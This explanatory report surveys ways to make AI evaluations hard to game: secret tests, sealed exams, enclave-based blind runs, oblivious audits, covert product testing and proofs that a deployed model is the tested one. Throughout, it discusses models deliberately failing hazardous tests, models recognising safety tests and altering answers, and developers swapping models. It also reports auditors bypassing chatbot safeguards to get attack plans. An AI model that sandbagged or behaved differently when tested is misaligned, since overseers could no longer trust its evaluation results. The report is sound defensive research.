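Secret questions can at least expose a model that was trained to fail only the published ones. Suppose a company trains its model to fail the 200 published tasks, and the model's score on them drops to 17%. If the model solves 26% of 200 new tasks of the same difficulty, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists uneven performance on equally difficult tasks among the signs that a model is hiding its abilities. This comparison would miss a model that fails at everything hazardous, because it would do equally badly on both sets.

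To catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, the evaluator has to make the test look like real use. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a model and then decides whether to release a second copy into the real world. Suppose the evaluator does so only if the first copy behaves well. If the model can't tell testing from real use, and misbehaves with probability p in either, the chance that it passes the test and then misbehaves is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. With ten tests the maximum falls to about 3.5%. A model that recognises every test faces no such limit. The same reasoning applies to a switch that the developer has hidden in the model. If nothing about the test triggers the switch, the model must be weak in both settings or strong in both.

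This kind of secrecy is hard to achieve. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that in a misalignment test by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% on a measure of recognising the test and adjusting their answers. Dangerous-capability tests may be even easier to spot, because few ordinary customers ask for help with a virus, and the developer usually knows which account belongs to the evaluator.

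When a developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, correcting for memorised answers helps the company, because those answers make the model look more dangerous. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened several programming tests for signs of memorised problems and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. This guards against overstating the model's programming ability, but the same procedure could hide a danger if applied to a test of dangerous abilities.

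Suppose the company says that its model had memorised 13 of the 52 tasks it solved. If the company marks those 13 wrong, the model has solved 39 of 200 tasks, or 19.5%, and passes. If the company removes them from the test, the model has solved 39 of 187, or 20.9%, and fails. The evaluator should therefore fix the rule for contaminated items before the run, and somebody other than the developer should decide which items it covers. Replacing contaminated items with new tasks would be better still.

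### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an event for language models along the lines of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including time limits and scoring, and invite people to submit tasks. Task authors can't enter models in the same round.
2. A small committee selects the tasks, checks that they don't overlap with existing material, and looks for loopholes. Even the types of task stay secret.
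3. The committee freezes the tasks and scoring code in an encrypted archive and publishes its hash.
4. Developers freeze their models before anyone reveals a task.
5. The organisers test every model with the same software and settings.
6. They publish the results and then the tasks, scoring code and test software.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. When the organisers release the archive, anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the published one. This check would expose an evaluator that had replaced 13 awkward tasks after seeing the results. The organisers encrypt the archive before hashing it because anyone who guessed the contents of an unencrypted file could confirm the guess by hashing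 it.

A published hash doesn't show that the tasks are good or that nobody leaked them. An evaluator could also prepare ten tests, publish a hash for each, and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result. A public register could prevent this if every hash were numbered and the rules required the evaluator to reveal every test, or at least explain why any were kept secret.

Freezing the models stops developers from tuning them after the tasks are released. It works best when the organisers hold a copy of the model and run it themselves. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the organisers would rely on the developer's promise not to change the version, and would repeat a few questions to see whether the answers shifted. Cruz and Aji treat such results as weaker evidence, because these precautions can't reveal whether the developer is secretly passing questions to another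 system. Freezing also doesn't stop a developer that wants a low score from submitting a weakened model.

Nobody has run the event yet. Cruz and Aji suggest a pilot with five to ten tasks and 100 to 500 examples per task, which would take three or four months from the call for tasks to the end of testing. A developer with a launch date is unlikely to wait that long, so an evaluator using this method for safety tests would need to have a stock of sealed tasks ready.

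### Secrecy and scrutiny

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't criticise them. People who have looked closely at public tests have found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original test's 731 tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had grading tests that rejected correct solutions. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a fault like that would make the model look safer than it is. A secret test may have just as many faults, but far fewer people could notice them.

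Secrecy also protects a biased evaluator, because outsiders see only the score. An evaluator that wanted to please the company could choose harder tasks, and one that wanted an alarming result could choose easier ones.

A hidden test can also be slanted unintentionally. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI developers, customers, investors and regulators. When they replaced public tests with private ones, the gap between a model's score and how well it served its users shrank on 10 of 13 tests but widened on three. The private version of a clinical test, for example, gave more credit for general reasoning and less for medical knowledge. Scores rose because the models were better at reasoning, but users were no better off. The simulation shows why somebody should compare a hidden test with what it is supposed to measure. It can't show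 how common such differences between public and private tests are in practice, because the researchers built them into the simulation.

Defenders of secret tests can reply that the secrecy need not be total or permanent. If the evaluator releases the tasks later, outsiders can look for faults, but the model may have been on sale for months by then, so the rules would have to let outsiders reopen the verdict. Some material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, may never be safe to publish. Cruz and Aji suggest redacting parts of security-sensitive tasks or delaying their release.

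A second reviewer, who needs to be independent of both the evaluator and the developer, can read even the most hazardous tasks before the test begins, but is one more person who could leak the questions. Cruz and Aji also propose that different groups select the tasks, run the test and write the report, so that no single group controls the whole process.

The evaluator can also publish a sample of the tasks, but if it picks them itself, it can show only its best work. A public lottery would be fairer, and the evaluator could make it verifiable by publishing a separate hash of every task beforehand. If 40 of the 200 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the evaluator had slanted the test with 150 harder tasks and only 50 easier ones, the sample would contain five easier tasks on average, instead of the ten expected from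 a balanced test.

The MuSR experiment suggests that published samples also help a developer prepare for the hidden tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues measured only score increases, but a dishonest company might use samples in the same way to train its model to fail those tasks.

More openness therefore means writing more tests, which is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. If the AI Security Institute had published the design of Zero Energy after testing GPT-6 Astra, it would have had to repeat five months of work for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra was released.

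## Blinded test runs by third parties

Most frontier models run on their developers' own servers, so once an evaluator puts a secret question to the model, the developer could save the question for training or alter the answer. Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on promises not to keep logs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly. A blinded run offers stronger protection, because a party that could influence the result lacks the information it would need to do so.

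### Who doesn't know what

The idea is familiar from medicine. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so their hopes can't affect the treatment or the symptoms they report. In a test of an AI model, there are four things worth hiding from somebody:

| Who is in the dark | What they don't know | Closest counterpart | What this prevents |
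|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The questions | Doctors who can't give extra care to the patients on the drug, because they don't know who those patients are | Training on the test; altering awkward answers |
| Evaluator | The model's weights | A pharmacist who hands out a coded drug without knowing how to make it | Theft of the model |
| Grader | Which model gave an answer | A radiologist who reads scans without knowing who had the treatment | Grading that favours one model |
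| Company | That a test is taking place | A restaurant inspector who books as an ordinary customer | Special treatment for the evaluator |

In AI testing, "double-blind" usually means that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Both sides may still know exactly what they are testing, unlike the doctors in a double-blind drug trial. Hiding the weights protects the developer's property but doesn't strengthen the evidence. It makes cheating a little easier, since the evaluator can't examine the model. Evaluators accept this because developers rarely hand over their weights.

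Blinding the graders costs little and needs no special hardware. Suppose the developer's staff want to strike out 13 of their model's 52 successes. If the evaluator mixes in answers from two other models that also solved 52 tasks each, staff who can't tell the models apart would have to strike out about 39 successes to remove 13 of their own. VentureBeat reports that Prolific, which recruits people for research, uses blind testing to compare chatbots. Blinding works less well when a model has a recognisable style, and the developer's staff know their own model's style best.

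### Secure enclaves and attestation

An evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions if both sides send their secrets to a computer that neither can look into. This requires a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides the data it processes and can prove which software it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how it works.

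The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. An owner who removed the computer's memory would find only scrambled data.

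Encryption doesn't tell the evaluator what the software inside will do with the questions. A program could decrypt them and send a copy to the developer. The evaluator therefore asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware saying which software is running. The process has four steps:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before handing over control.
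2. The chip signs the list of hashes.
3. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the statement contains a random number it has just supplied, which rules out an old statement.
4. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends its questions only if they all match.

The last step requires a reliable list of expected hashes. If the source code is public and always produces exactly the same program, anyone can rebuild the program and calculate its hash. Otherwise, the evaluator knows that a particular program is running but not what it does.

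Computer scientists illustrate such a machine with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire sends in a balance after checking that the enclave is running this program. AI tests are harder because the two sides may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues let each side do so if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

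This assumes that the chip works as specified and that its manufacturer doesn't conspire with the computer's owner. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a similar system on Amazon's servers, cites attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, interfere with the enclave while it runs, or give the chip false information about where its data is stored. Once researchers discover such a flaw, evaluators can use attestation to refuse any enclave that still runs the faulty version.

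### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says the aim was to keep test questions out of future training data.

The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, works there. AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class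 AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, another non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the two sides.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
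2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. In the pilot this was an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, in Google's cloud.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both sides send their real files to the enclave through encrypted connections.
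6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from any blacked-out parts, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Trask and colleagues don't report any scores or the number of questions, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work but not that the model is safe. They put the extra computation at under 5% and say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

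An earlier trial had pointed to that obstacle. In 2024, OpenMined ran a rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the joint session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and participants spent the rest writing and approving the computation.

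| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five public rows on biology | Unreleased prompts on many kinds of harm |
| Owner of the computers | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the attestation | NVIDIA and Microsoft | Google |

The later pilot made a considerable advance by protecting real secrets. But the rehearsal separated the roles better, because Anthropic neither owned the computers nor vouched for them. The rehearsal's weakness was that Anthropic could read the institute's test code, as Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They add that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the model's owner could approve or refuse every research question. A developer with that power can block an awkward test without cheating.

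### If the developer is dishonest

The pilot protects well against accidents. If Google is honest, the questions can't end up in the training data of its next model through a forgotten log. There is no sign that Google cheated, and it had little to gain from doing so on an old model whose scores nobody published. But another developer could use the same arrangement when a launch depends on the result, and it would have several ways to cheat.

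An enclave protects its users from the computer's owner, assuming that the owner and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. A cloud company usually has no stake in what its customers compute, but here the cloud company, Google, also owned the model. AVERI also couldn't rely on the chipmakers alone, because Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore depended on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running the right software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google.

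Outsiders also could not inspect some of the code, because the software that runs Gemini contains proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering work to replace with public ones. AVERI knowingly accepted this. In principle, the proprietary code could save the questions, or recognise a hazardous one and return a refusal. The enclave's operating system posed a smaller problem. Its source is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can rebuild an identical copy because each build uses a private signing key.

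*Double Blind Evals* nevertheless claims "cryptographic guarantees" that the questions don't reach the model's owner. Because of these gaps, the guarantee holds only for people who already trust Google not to exploit them. A developer could close most of the gaps by renting computers from a competitor, letting the evaluator check the chipmakers' signatures directly, and running the model with public software. No step requires a scientific breakthrough, though the last would take a lot of work.

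Even a perfect enclave wouldn't show whether the developer had uploaded a weakened model, because the evaluator can't see the weights. Beers and Toner expected future systems to include checks against such swaps, which the next section covers. A model that the developer has trained to fail hazardous tasks will also fail them inside an enclave.

Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. A developer with that power could end a run when it suspected that the evaluator had found something, then blame a technical fault. The registered plan should therefore count interrupted runs, and the evaluator should start the enclave.

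The arrangement also gives a biased evaluator more freedom. Google could see neither AVERI's questions nor the model's responses, so it would have had trouble contesting an unfair grade. A second evaluator could solve this by grading a random sample of the answers without knowing AVERI's grades.

Larger models will be harder to test in this way. The pilot needed a single H100, while the biggest frontier models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might one day help with tests of hacking ability, but they haven't tried it. A test like Zero Energy would need a simulated network as well as the model, and each run would take hours of computing.

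### Hiding which answers count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot et al.) presents R²esPIR, a method that doesn't depend on trusted chips. The company answers every question in a large pool but never learns which answers the auditor reads.

The method relies on private information retrieval, a way to fetch one entry from a database without the owner finding out which. It works like this:

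1. The auditor and the company agree on the pool of questions.
2. The company records its model's answers in a database and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
3. For each answer it wants, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one in the right position and zeros everywhere else.
4. The company's computer multiplies the database by this list without decrypting it and returns the encrypted result.
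5. The auditor decrypts the result, which contains the chosen answer.

This is fast enough for practical use. One retrieval took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte one.

Godinot and colleagues apply this to their audit of whether a yes-or-no system favours one of two groups. The auditor measures the gap between the groups' shares of favourable answers and tolerates a gap up to some limit. Two changed answers were enough to hide an excess of 0.01 in an ordinary audit of 400 queries. If the auditor reads only 400 answers from a pool of 2,000, the company has to make changes throughout the pool. According to the paper, this many are enough:

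changes = (excess + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

The excess is how far the true gap is above the limit, and δ is the risk of failing that the company will accept. The smaller group has n queries in the auditor's sample and N in the pool. With an excess of 0.01, δ = 0.05, n = 200 and N = 1,000, the formula gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes.

The auditor catches the changes with control questions, to which it already knows the model's true answers. It might have collected them earlier through the public product. Suppose the auditor has five, and each has an 80% chance of looking like any other question to the company. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is then:

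- ordinary audit: 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ ≈ 2%
- hidden selection: 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 220/2,000)⁵ ≈ 37%

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the theorem shows that 220 changes are enough to pass with 95% probability, but not that the company needs that many. If each group's share of favourable answers is fairly close to one half, an ordinary sampling calculation suggests that about 80 changes would be enough, which lowers the chance of detection to about 15%. A company willing to accept an even chance of passing could make ten changes and face the same 2% risk of detection as in an ordinary audit.

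The formula also fails when the limit is below about 0.21, because the company would have to bring the gap in the pool down to 0.209 below the limit, and a gap can't be smaller than zero. The figure of 220 therefore applies only if the auditor tolerates a larger gap. Such an auditor would pass a bank that approved loans for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 0.20.

### The experiments on three datasets

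Godinot and colleagues applied their method to models trained on three datasets. One concerns credit-card defaults, another (COMPAS) criminal reoffending, and the third (HateDay) hate speech on Twitter. They made seven comparisons between groups, and in each they assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap. The pool was twice the size of the auditor's sample. These are five of the comparisons, with 50 control questions:

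| Dataset and grouping | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden selection | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

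HateDay produced the weakest result because the smaller group made up only about 8% of the pool and the gap was 0.008. The company could remove the gap by changing 26 of the 36,450 answers. An auditor would need about 1,200 control questions for a 50% chance of catching one of those changes.

The detection rates come from the formulas, and nobody acted as a company trying to evade the audit. By the paper's figures, the limit was also too strict for the 95%-style guarantee in all seven comparisons, even though the experiments required only an 80% chance of passing. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues assume that the company removes its entire gap from the pool, whereas in the ordinary audit it removes only half. That difference alone roughly doubles the share of altered answers and, when there are few controls, the chance of detection. A company that removed half the gap from the pool would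 run about the same risk of detection as in an ordinary audit and would pass about half the time.

Hiding the selection still forces the company to choose between a real risk of failing and altering more answers, whereas in an ordinary audit it knows exactly which answers to change and can be certain of passing. The auditor can make that choice harder by using a bigger sample, balancing the groups and collecting more controls.

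### When the answers are free text

The calculations above concern yes-or-no answers. Godinot and colleagues expect the method to extend to answers with several categories, and leave continuous outputs for later work. A language model's text answers often vary in wording each time, so an auditor can't treat every departure from a known answer as cheating. Somebody has to judge whether the new answer is worse and whether chance could explain it. A company could also spoil a working attack program by altering one line, and the change would look much like an ordinary mistake.

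The arithmetic works again if graders mark each answer as a success or a failure. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 tasks from a pool of 2,000, and the company's model would solve 520 of the 2,000. In an ordinary test, where the company knows which 200 tasks count, it has to spoil 13 successes to pass. If it can't tell which tasks count, it has to spoil about 200 to be 95% sure of passing.

But the evaluator would have to write ten times as many hazardous tasks and show them all to the company, losing the secrecy of a held-out test. The company would have to run every task, and 2,000 tasks would cost about $336,000 if each cost the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into Zero Energy. Control questions would also be scarce, because the evaluator can't learn what the model can do without its safeguards from a public product that refuses hazardous requests.

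Godinot and colleagues mention an alternative in which the model processes encrypted questions directly. The company would then see none of the questions, and the two sides wouldn't need to agree on a pool. For now, such computation is slow and often requires changes to the model. Like R²esPIR and the enclave, it also wouldn't catch a company that trains its model to fail hazardous tasks, since that company never has to alter an answer.

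### Covert tests of public products

An evaluator can avoid much of this machinery by not telling the company about the test. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

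Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards in every case, including refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts, but its staff bypassed them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. GAO was concerned that the chatbots had assembled existing information into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

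According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned the chatbots to one of two scenarios. It labeled the results A to D, so readers can't tell from the published summary which company's product did what. The companies' officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

GAO's results show that a determined user could get past the safeguards on each of the four products, which is hard to learn from a developer's own refusal rate. The results don't show how often an attacker would succeed, and they don't rank the products, because the products didn't all face the same scenario.

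In an announced test, the company can give the evaluator's account a stricter filter, a more cautious model or closer human monitoring. A covert tester gets what other customers get, and can also see how the company responds when it notices something suspicious. The tester has to vary the accounts and the wording because a company can learn an inspector's habits, as Meta's handling of its Ad Library shows. Even if nobody at the company knows about the test, the model may still recognise it from the content of the questions.

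Evaluators can combine the two approaches by sending the same questions through an official account and several ordinary ones. If the official account gets noticeably safer answers, the company needs to explain the difference. A fair comparison requires asking each question several times, because answers vary by chance, and using the same settings on every account.

Covert testing is riskier for private researchers than for a government office. A company can close researchers' accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Beers and Toner recommend a legal safe harbour to protect auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals. The law would also have to distinguish genuine auditors from criminals posing as auditors, perhaps by having researchers register their plans confidentially with a public body.

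An undercover customer can't test a model before its release or switch off a released model's safeguards, so tests that require either still depend on access from the developer.

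## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even a sound test gives users no information about the model they use if the evaluator tested a different one. Suppose the company with the 200 hazardous tasks gives its evaluator a weakened model that solves 17% of them, then sells a model that solves 26%. Preregistration, secret questions and a blinded run could all work as intended, and the evaluator would truthfully report a pass.

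A test result applies to a product only if the product runs the tested weights with the same filters, standing instructions and tools. For the result to describe the company's risks as a whole, the company must also not be running any undeclared models. These conditions need separate checks, because a company could prove that its chatbot runs the tested weights while its own staff use a stronger model that no evaluator has seen.

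Checking the weights is easy if the developer releases them. An evaluator that runs the model itself can publish the file's hash, and anyone who downloads the model can compare it with the hash of their own copy. If Chatbot Arena had done this with Llama 4 Maverick, the first person to download the public version would have noticed the swap. The method works today for models of any size, but most frontier developers keep their weights secret.

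### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can prove which model it uses without revealing the model. Its example is an insurer whose secret model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and customers want to know that the insurer still uses the model that passed the audit.

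The insurer first needs a cryptographic commitment, which is a published code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. The insurer calculates this code from the model and a secret random number.

It also needs zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here the statement is that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question. The exchange goes like this:

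1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor sends test cases. The insurer proves how well the committed model did on them.
3. If the model passes, the auditor signs the commitment.
4. A customer submits a claim. The insurer returns the decision with a proof that it came from the committed model, and the customer's software checks the proof against the signed commitment.

If the insurer switched to another model after the audit, it could no longer produce valid proofs. Unlike an enclave's attestation, these proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer.

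### Commit first, then test

The exchange can still fail if the insurer sees the test cases before it commits to a model, because it can then prepare one that does well on those cases and badly on others. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Every proof was valid, because the committed model had given those answers.

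Also proving that the company trained the model correctly would not have helped, because the company chose the training data. Newer proofs of training have the same limit, although they now cover much larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the weakness depends on using public test data, which their designers had envisaged. The main experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. However, a bigger model would not remove the flaw, because it lies in the order of events.

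The remedy is for the company to commit to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, independently of the model and its training data, and the proof follows. Cruz and Aji's sealed exam uses the same order.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, δ a margin and *n* the number of cases. The auditor passes the model if its error rate in the sample is at most *t* + δ. Then:

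chance of a wrong verdict ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

A verdict is wrong if a model whose true error rate is at most *t* fails, or one whose true rate is above *t* + 2δ passes. With 10,000 cases and a margin δ of two percentage points, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.1%. Halving the margin while keeping the chance below 0.1% takes 40,000 cases.

Tests of dangerous abilities are much smaller. With 200 tasks, the same formula requires a margin of about 14 points. If the limit were 20%, a pass would guarantee only that the model solves less than about 48% of such tasks. The formula is cautious, though. If an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error, an exact calculation puts the true rate of a model with 39 successes out of 200 below about 25%.

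This order also makes the questions easier to keep secret, because they have to stay hidden only until the company commits to a model. But each new version of the model needs a new commitment and new questions.

New questions still won't expose a model that the developer has trained to fail every hazardous task. The proofs would correctly show that customers were using the tested model, even though that model was rigged.

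### Proofs for large language models

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for fairly small models. One system, zkLLM, had reached 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve handles a compressed release of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, while hiding the weights.

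Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the computing overhead of the proofs at 70 to 95 times. That rules out proving every reply, but an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose the company secretly uses another model for 1% of its replies. As in Kaur's calculation for rare behaviours, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one swap, provided that the auditor picks the replies after the company has sent them and demands a full proof of each. Even at the 95-times figure, 300 proofs would take about as much computing as 28,500 ordinary replies, which is very little for a company with millions of users.

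The harder problem is that FlashProve doesn't prove the calculation companies normally run. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, while a proof needs exact arithmetic. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that the most likely next token (a word or part of one) differed between the two versions at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A company would have to serve the whole-number version, or some replies would fail the check even if the company was honest.

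FlashProve also checks only one token per proof by default. It can check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and it can't detect whether the company cut the reply short. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including the random choices between likely words. It took 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. But each proof leaks a little information, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only open models.

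An option that takes much less computation is to give a copy of the weights to somebody both sides trust, who re-runs a sample of the replies. *TOPLOC* describes a method in which the provider stores 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens. In its tests, the checker caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the checker can reproduce a reply almost exactly if the provider also shares the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The obstacle is persuading a developer to share its weights, which are its most valuable file.

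Spot checks of the calculation could reduce the computing time needed for verification without revealing the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a record of the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the same kind of model. The provider then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of the record, including some of the weights. One check may miss a swapped model, so the method relies on repeated checks.

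### Filters, prompts and tools

Proving that the deployed model has the same weights as the tested one doesn't show that the company kept its filters on. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that providers commit to their system prompts, number formats and decoding rules in addition to their weights. It also proposes that they prove random samples of the model's ordinary computation instead of an integer version of it.

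By default, the proposal allows errors in just under half of the computation and just under half of the generated tokens. These limits would catch a company that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but a company could alter a few sentences in a dangerous answer and stay within them. Lowering both limits to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The first version also leaves out external classifiers, separate AI models that many developers use as safety filters. Song tested the full method mostly on small models, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds.

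For now, evaluators mostly rely on the developer to report changes to its filters, prompts and tools. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. A change in a published hash of the configuration could trigger the lapse, but a dishonest developer could loosen a filter without updating the hash. Until someone can verify the running system, covert tests are the best protection against undisclosed changes.

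### Comparing the answers of two interfaces

An outsider with no access to the weights can still look for a swap by comparing answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under suspicion. They measure how similar any two answers are by counting the positions at which they match, then calculate:

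distance = similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If both interfaces serve the same model, the result should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. The test also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each check cost less than a dollar.

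In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. As *DiFR* describes it, the auditor generates about 100 answers on a trusted copy of the model and checks where the suspect answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

Two tests are designed to detect a provider that swaps the model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks each service for random numbers or strings, because different models produce different patterns when asked for random output. A pilot on known models determines how many requests the audit needs. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. It adjusts for settings that shift all the scores together,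 then counts the answers that remain unusual.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests | False alarms | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 | 5% | Median of 77.4% if the provider has altered the model behind every answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy and likely substitutes | Set by a pilot | 1.7% | 85% on average if 30% of answers come from a substitute, for pairs the pilot could tell apart |
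| Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights | 200 | At most 6.9% at 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 comparisons if 10% of answers come from a substitute |

The false-alarm rates matter because honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the 2024 and 2025 tests to tolerate normal differences in settings, neither could detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. On long answers from one service, their own test almost never detected that the previous release of the same model had replaced the current one, even when this happened for a quarter of requests.

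That is a serious weakness if the developer is the adversary, because a developer trying to deceive an evaluator would probably submit a model closely related to its product. Most known swaps involve resellers, who use cruder methods. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 interfaces from unofficial resellers and found that 45.83% failed an identity check, including some sold as GPT-5 that resembled much cheaper models. These results don't show whether the companies that train frontier models make such swaps. A cheater who knows the test can also prepare for it. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

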